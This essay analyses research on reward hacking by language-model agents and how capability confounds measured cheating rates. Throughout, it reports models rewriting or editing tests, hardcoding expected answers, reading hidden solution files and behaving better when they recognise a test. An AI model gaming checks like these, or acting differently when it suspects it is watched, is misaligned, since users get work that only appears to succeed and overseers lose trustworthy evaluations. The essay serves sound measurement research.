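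For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the researchers also removed the cheating examples before SFT and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of problems. The two versions had the same size and the same flawed reward, so a small amount of data caused the difference in cheating. The model was already able to cheat but apparently needed examples to start doing so.

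The way the models cheated points to the same conclusion. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the check so that it passed. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without SFT, instead changed the target to a number it could reach. In a further experiment on three 3-billion-parameter models, the researchers kept the number of SFT examples at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheating examples. Cheating began earlier when the share was higher.

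The apparent effect of size depended on this earlier training. Without SFT, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to cheat, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not. After SFT with cheating examples, Qwen3-8B cheated far more than Qwen3-4B, whose cheating rate stayed below 20%. A study of only one pair would have reached a conclusion about scale that the other pair contradicts. The pairs come from different model generations, so SFT may not be the only reason for the reversal.

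Discovery does not explain why Llama3.1-8B almost never cheated, even after SFT on the same examples as the other models. It may have needed more examples, since the smaller Llama3.2-3B stayed below 20% after the original SFT but reached about 80% in the experiment with higher shares. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training could also be responsible. The same examples can affect two models very differently, so to isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to start the models at the same measured rates of cheating and honest success.

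## Do more capable released agents cheat more often?

Developers rarely publish the rewards they use to train their products, so most studies of released agents give many models the same tasks and count how often each one cheats. More capable models cheat less in some of these tests and more in others. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the tasks and scoring rather than in the models' tendency to cheat.

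### Does the model need to cheat?

A model that can solve a task honestly has less reason to cheat on it. Let *s* be the share of tasks a model solves honestly, and *c* the share of the remaining tasks on which it cheats. If it never cheats on a task it can solve, its overall cheating rate is (1 − *s*) × *c*.

Suppose two models both cheat on 20% of the tasks they cannot solve.

| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
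|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks: solves honestly | 90% | 50% |
| Ordinary tasks: cheats | 2% | 10% |
| Harder tasks: solves honestly | 50% | 10% |
| Harder tasks: cheats | 10% | 18% |

The stronger model looks more honest on both sets, and both models look worse on the harder set, but neither model's disposition has changed. The stronger model could even be more likely to cheat when it can't solve a task and still have the lower overall rate. If it cheated on 60% of the ordinary tasks it couldn't solve, its overall rate would be 6%, compared with the weaker model's 10%.

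This problem affects real comparisons, such as the one in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), which gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems along with most of the tests, which the agents could read and edit. On the 145 problems with sound tests, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4) wrote expected answers into its program three times, and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5) did so once. But Claude Code failed to solve 84 of the problems honestly, compared with 33 for Codex, so they cheated on 3.6% and 3.0% of the problems they didn't solve honestly. Four cases are too few to show that the agents are equally honest, but a difference in skill could explain all of the threefold difference in their overall rates.

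Gabor and colleagues also ran ten models in a single agent program. Across all ten, they found no significant trend in cheating with release date. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, cheating fell as the models solved more problems, but the researchers warn that it may only have moved to harder tasks. The downward trend also depends heavily on the oldest of these models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which cheated far more than any other model on the problems with sound tests.

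### Poor generalization can look like cheating

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured cheating indirectly. Agents had to build 30 pieces of software, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. They could see tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining and grouping one at a time, and a hidden test would use both in one query. The "reward hacking gap" is the visible pass rate minus the hidden one. Models with higher MMLU scores had smaller gaps, but even the strongest models had one.

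Nearly all the models passed almost every visible test, so the gap is roughly the share of hidden tests that a model failed. The trend with MMLU therefore shows little more than that more capable models write better software. The study's other main result has the same problem. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, but longer programs are also harder to get right.

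The gap does not distinguish cheating from honest failure. Zhao and colleagues argue that any gap reflects gaming, because the specification required the features to work together. They also found a clear case of cheating, a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up stored answers to the visible tests. But an agent can honestly try to build a database and still fail to connect its parts, and this would also produce a gap.

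New tests of single features would help to distinguish a program that memorized answers, which would fail them, from one with badly connected parts, which would pass them and fail only tests of combinations. Reading the code also helps. Gabor and colleagues examined 14 programs that passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. They judged seven to be reward hacking, three to be rough heuristics, and four to be honest mistakes, such as a slow algorithm or a missed edge case.

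An agent's transcript can show whether the agent knew about a shortcut. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven agents to build predictive models from synthetic data. In one task, the same users or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could raise its score by looking up their earlier results. That didn't help on a hidden test with new users. Across three tasks, language-model judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Another judge searched those runs for signs of awareness, such as naming the shortcut or questioning the method. Six of the seven agents showed awareness in at least 88% of these runs, but Kimi K2.5 showed none in 47% of its runs.

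Most of this exploitation was therefore probably not accidental. However, an agent can notice a shortcut without realizing that the user would object. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 78% of its reward-hacking runs. Warning the agents against such shortcuts reduced the average rate by only 6.2 percentage points, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain all of it.

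### Impossible tasks

When a task has no honest solution, even a highly capable model can pass only by cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created such tasks by altering the tests for coding problems to contradict the written instructions, then told agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone. GPT-5 passed 54% of one set of altered tasks from real software projects. More capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

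This design removes one effect of capability but leaves another, because the score counts only successful cheating. Suppose two models each try to cheat on 60% of tasks. If the stronger one succeeds in 90% of its attempts and the weaker one in 40%, their scores will be 54% and 24%, even though they are equally willing to cheat. Counting attempts keeps this difference in success rates out of the score. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) counted attempts on tasks from which the answers had been carefully removed. Nearly every model still searched for them, mostly on the hardest tasks.

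Cheating rates on impossible tasks also depend heavily on the instructions. On shorter coding problems, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. On the software projects, letting agents flag a faulty task for human attention cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. Some of what looks like a willingness to cheat may be a guess about what the user wants when the instructions and the tests disagree.

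Cheating rates on impossible tasks are also a poor guide to cheating rates on tasks that a model can solve. In one of the tasks in Prasad and colleagues' study, agents had to predict coin flips from random numbers, so no honest method could beat 50%. The judges found reward hacking in 16.3% of these runs, compared with 82.5% in the task with repeated users, where honest methods worked reasonably well. The judges were more lenient on the coin flips, since they didn't count reading the test answers as cheating if the agent's final program didn't rely on them. Still, the high rate in the other task shows that agents also cheat when they could make progress honestly. The shortcut in that task earned a better score than the best honest solution could.

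### Tasks matched to each model's ability

Researchers can instead adjust the difficulty of the tasks for each model so that all the models succeed equally often. The setup in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* suits this approach because the planted exploits stay available as a puzzle gets harder. For example, harder versions of the Tower of Hanoi have more disks, but the solution is still in a hidden file. The researchers tested five models on three puzzles at five levels of difficulty, and most of the models cheated more as the puzzles got harder.

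Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found the same pattern in 13 models working on data and programming tasks. All 13 cheated more on harder versions of the tasks, which had the same exploits but took about twice as many steps to complete honestly. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which never cheated on the standard versions, cheated on 1.8% and 1.2% of the harder ones.

The formula above predicts such a rise without any change in disposition, so these results show only that difficulty matters. Comparing dispositions would require testing a strong model at a high difficulty and a weak model at a lower one, chosen so that each wins half its games honestly. This would take far more than the ten games per combination in the puzzle study. A model that wins half its games in the long run wins between three and seven games out of ten about 89% of the time, so many apparent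 matches would be wrong.

It would also require measuring honest ability in games with no exploit available. The puzzle study's leaderboard instead reports how often each model won the games in which it didn't cheat. If a model cheats mainly in games it is about to lose, the remaining games are easier than average, and its win rate will overstate its honest ability. With that caveat, the leaderboard's 12 models show little relationship between this win rate and cheating. The correlation is about +0.33, but it falls to +0.08 without the weakest model, Gemma 4 31B.

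### Rates among failures

A third remedy is to estimate *c* directly, by dividing the number of cheating runs by the number of tasks a model did not solve honestly. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) did this for hard questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, looking for shortcuts such as guessing a formula when the question called for a derivation. The last column of the table is the share of questions on which the model took a shortcut, divided by the share it did not answer correctly without a shortcut.

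| Model | Correct without a shortcut | Took a shortcut | Shortcuts among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 40.4% | 14.1% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.1% | 20.9% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26.0% | 38.2% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.7% | 60.4% | 64% |

Across models, this conditional rate had a correlation of −0.86 with accuracy, so weaker models tended to take more shortcuts even after adjusting for how often they were stuck. How often the models were stuck also doesn't fully explain the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 had taken shortcuts at Opus 4.7's conditional rate, its overall rate would have been 23%, not 38%.

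A shortcut here is often just a guess by a model that has to give an answer. When Xuan Ren and colleagues asked for a rigorous derivation and let three models decline to answer, shortcuts fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and the models declined 22.5% of the questions. The result may therefore have little bearing on agents that tamper with tests.

Conditioning on failure also introduces selection bias, in two ways. First, when a model cheats, we don't see whether it could have solved the task honestly. Suppose a model can solve 90 of 100 tasks. It cheats on two of the ten it can't solve and nine of the 90 it can. That leaves 19 tasks without an honest solution, and it cheated on 11 of them, so its cheating rate on tasks it can't solve appears to be 58% when it is really 20%. Xuan Ren and colleagues found signs of models taking shortcuts on problems they could solve. On competition mathematics, one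 instruction against shortcuts raised the share of correct, properly derived answers from 51.9% to 56.2%. Across all the hard questions, though, such instructions produced almost no gain, so few of the shortcuts seem to have replaced derivations that the models could have completed.

The other bias arises because a strong model fails only on the hardest tasks. Suppose any model that fails a medium task cheats on it 10% of the time, and any model that fails a very hard task cheats on it 40% of the time. A strong model that fails only ten very hard tasks has a conditional rate of 40%. A weak model that fails those ten and also 40 medium tasks has a rate of 16%. The strong model looks less honest, although the two would cheat equally often on any task they both failed.

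To avoid both biases, researchers can remove the exploit, record which tasks each model fails, then restore the exploit and compare the models on the tasks both failed. This comparison is fairer but covers only the hardest tasks, and the strong model may narrowly fail a task that the weak one has no chance of solving.

### Can the model find the exploit?

Even a fair estimate of *c* combines the ability to find an exploit with the willingness to use it. A weak model that finds 25% of exploits and uses 80% of them cheats on 20% of the tasks it can't solve. So does a strong model that finds every exploit and uses 20% of them. The weak model is much more willing to cheat, and its cheating rate would rise sharply if it got better at finding exploits.

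EleutherAI's experiments showed how to separate a model's ability to find exploits from its tendency to use them, by comparing how many it found when asked to look with how many it used when nobody asked. Asking a model to look for exploits could imply that it's allowed to use them, and planting exploits avoids that risk. Researchers could count from the logs how many agents came across the hidden solution file and how many of those opened it.

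A low rate can also reflect a lack of effort. In Prasad and colleagues' study, Kimi K2.5 had by far the lowest rate of reward hacking, 20.8%, but it recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs. In the other 79, the rate was 46.8%, close to GPT-5.4's 50.0%.

### Models that share a base

Released models sometimes share a base model but differ in later training, so size and pretraining can't explain a difference in how often they cheat. Thaman compared DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training relied mainly on SFT, with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from the same base model. V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The difference was similar in all four kinds of task.

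R1-Zero cheated 23 times as often as V3, and a greater need to cheat can't explain the difference. R1-Zero completed 81.2% of tasks correctly and V3 completed 77.8%. A correct run can also contain an exploit, but even if every one of R1-Zero's exploits produced a correct result, the number of tasks it failed to solve honestly would be only about 1.4 times V3's.

Something in the later training is therefore very likely responsible, but the comparison can't show that it was the reward, because the two models differ in their whole post-training, including the examples they learned from. R1-Zero may also have become better at finding exploits. Thaman calls the result an association, not an isolated effect of reinforcement learning. The review *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also treats it as suggestive and does not infer any general effect of scale from cheating rates across models.

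Results from the same benchmark are good evidence that capability alone is not enough to make a model cheat. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 completed almost the same share of tasks, 87.9% and 88.5%, but o3 cheated in 11.8% of cases and Opus 4.5 in none.

Khalifa and colleagues provide a better-controlled comparison, because they did the later training themselves. They trained models on their number puzzles with SFT and reinforcement learning, then tested them on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The reward hacking rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 4% in the original model to 41%. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was 3% after SFT and 17% after reinforcement learning. A flawed reward in one task can therefore increase cheating in another without any change in model size.

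### Rates for recent models

*Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these reward hacking rates for several models on tasks with no honest solution.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no warning against hacking | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, with a warning | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer, neutral prompt | 24.0% | 13.3% |
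| Using a computer, with a warning | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The more capable Mythos Preview cheated less in every row. A change in training could explain this, but a smaller need to cheat can't, because the tasks were impossible. The warning also reduced cheating much more in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6, and it seems to have made Opus 4.6 cheat more in the computer tasks. Better instruction-following could produce that difference without changing how a model behaves when it isn't warned.

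Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are versions of one model with different safeguards. In their September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that the model was less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task, but did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behavior.

Gabor and colleagues cite a test by the evaluator METR, which found reward hacking in 18 of 789 GPT-5 runs (2.3%) on long software and research tasks. Outside tests of newer models from OpenAI and Google give very different results. The test with shortcuts in the data and the one with exploits planted in games had four models in common.

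| Model | Shortcuts in data | Exploits in games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 19.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate of the four in one test and the second lowest in the other. So no single figure can measure a model's tendency to cheat, and a trend line through either column could be misleading.

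Some of the newest models behave differently when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. These are quick, tentative results from one environment, but they mean that Fable 5.2 might have a low cheating rate on a test partly because it recognizes the test.

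Across a broader set of environments, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. We don't know how much of that gap comes from the models recognizing tests. Anthropic found in an audit that awareness of being tested affected Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of how much the behavior changed, or in which direction.

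### What would explain a fall in cheating?

Gabor and colleagues report that the share of runs flagged as reward hacking on Anthropic's own coding tasks fell from 14% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The later model was more capable, but Anthropic may also have changed the rewards used in training. Separating these explanations would require results for both capability levels under both sets of rewards, and the published figures cover only two of those four combinations.

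| | Earlier rewards | Later rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 14% | Unknown |
| Later model | Unknown | 1% |

If the earlier model's rate fell to about 1% under the later rewards, while the later model's rate stayed near 14% under the earlier ones, the rewards would explain the change. The opposite pattern would point to the later model's capability, or to something else about its pretraining. If both rates were near 14%, the fall would have required both the later model and the later rewards.

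Even with all four cells, outsiders would need to know several other things about the two models:

- how often each solves the same tasks honestly when the exploits are removed, and how many of the exploits it can find
- which rewards and training environments the developer changed, including any hidden tests, repaired loopholes or penalties for cheating
- whether the new training included tasks similar to those in the evaluation
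- how often each model cheated before and after reinforcement learning, and how long that training lasted
- whether either model learned from the outputs of an earlier model that cheated
- whether the rates change when the model has reason to think it is being tested

Current disclosures fall well short of this. In the training section of its September 2026 system card, Anthropic describes post-training in one sentence, as rigorous training meant to produce an assistant that follows the values in its constitution. A developer could reveal much more without publishing its full recipe. For example, it could train each of two smaller models of different capability under both the old and new rewards, and report the four cheating rates.
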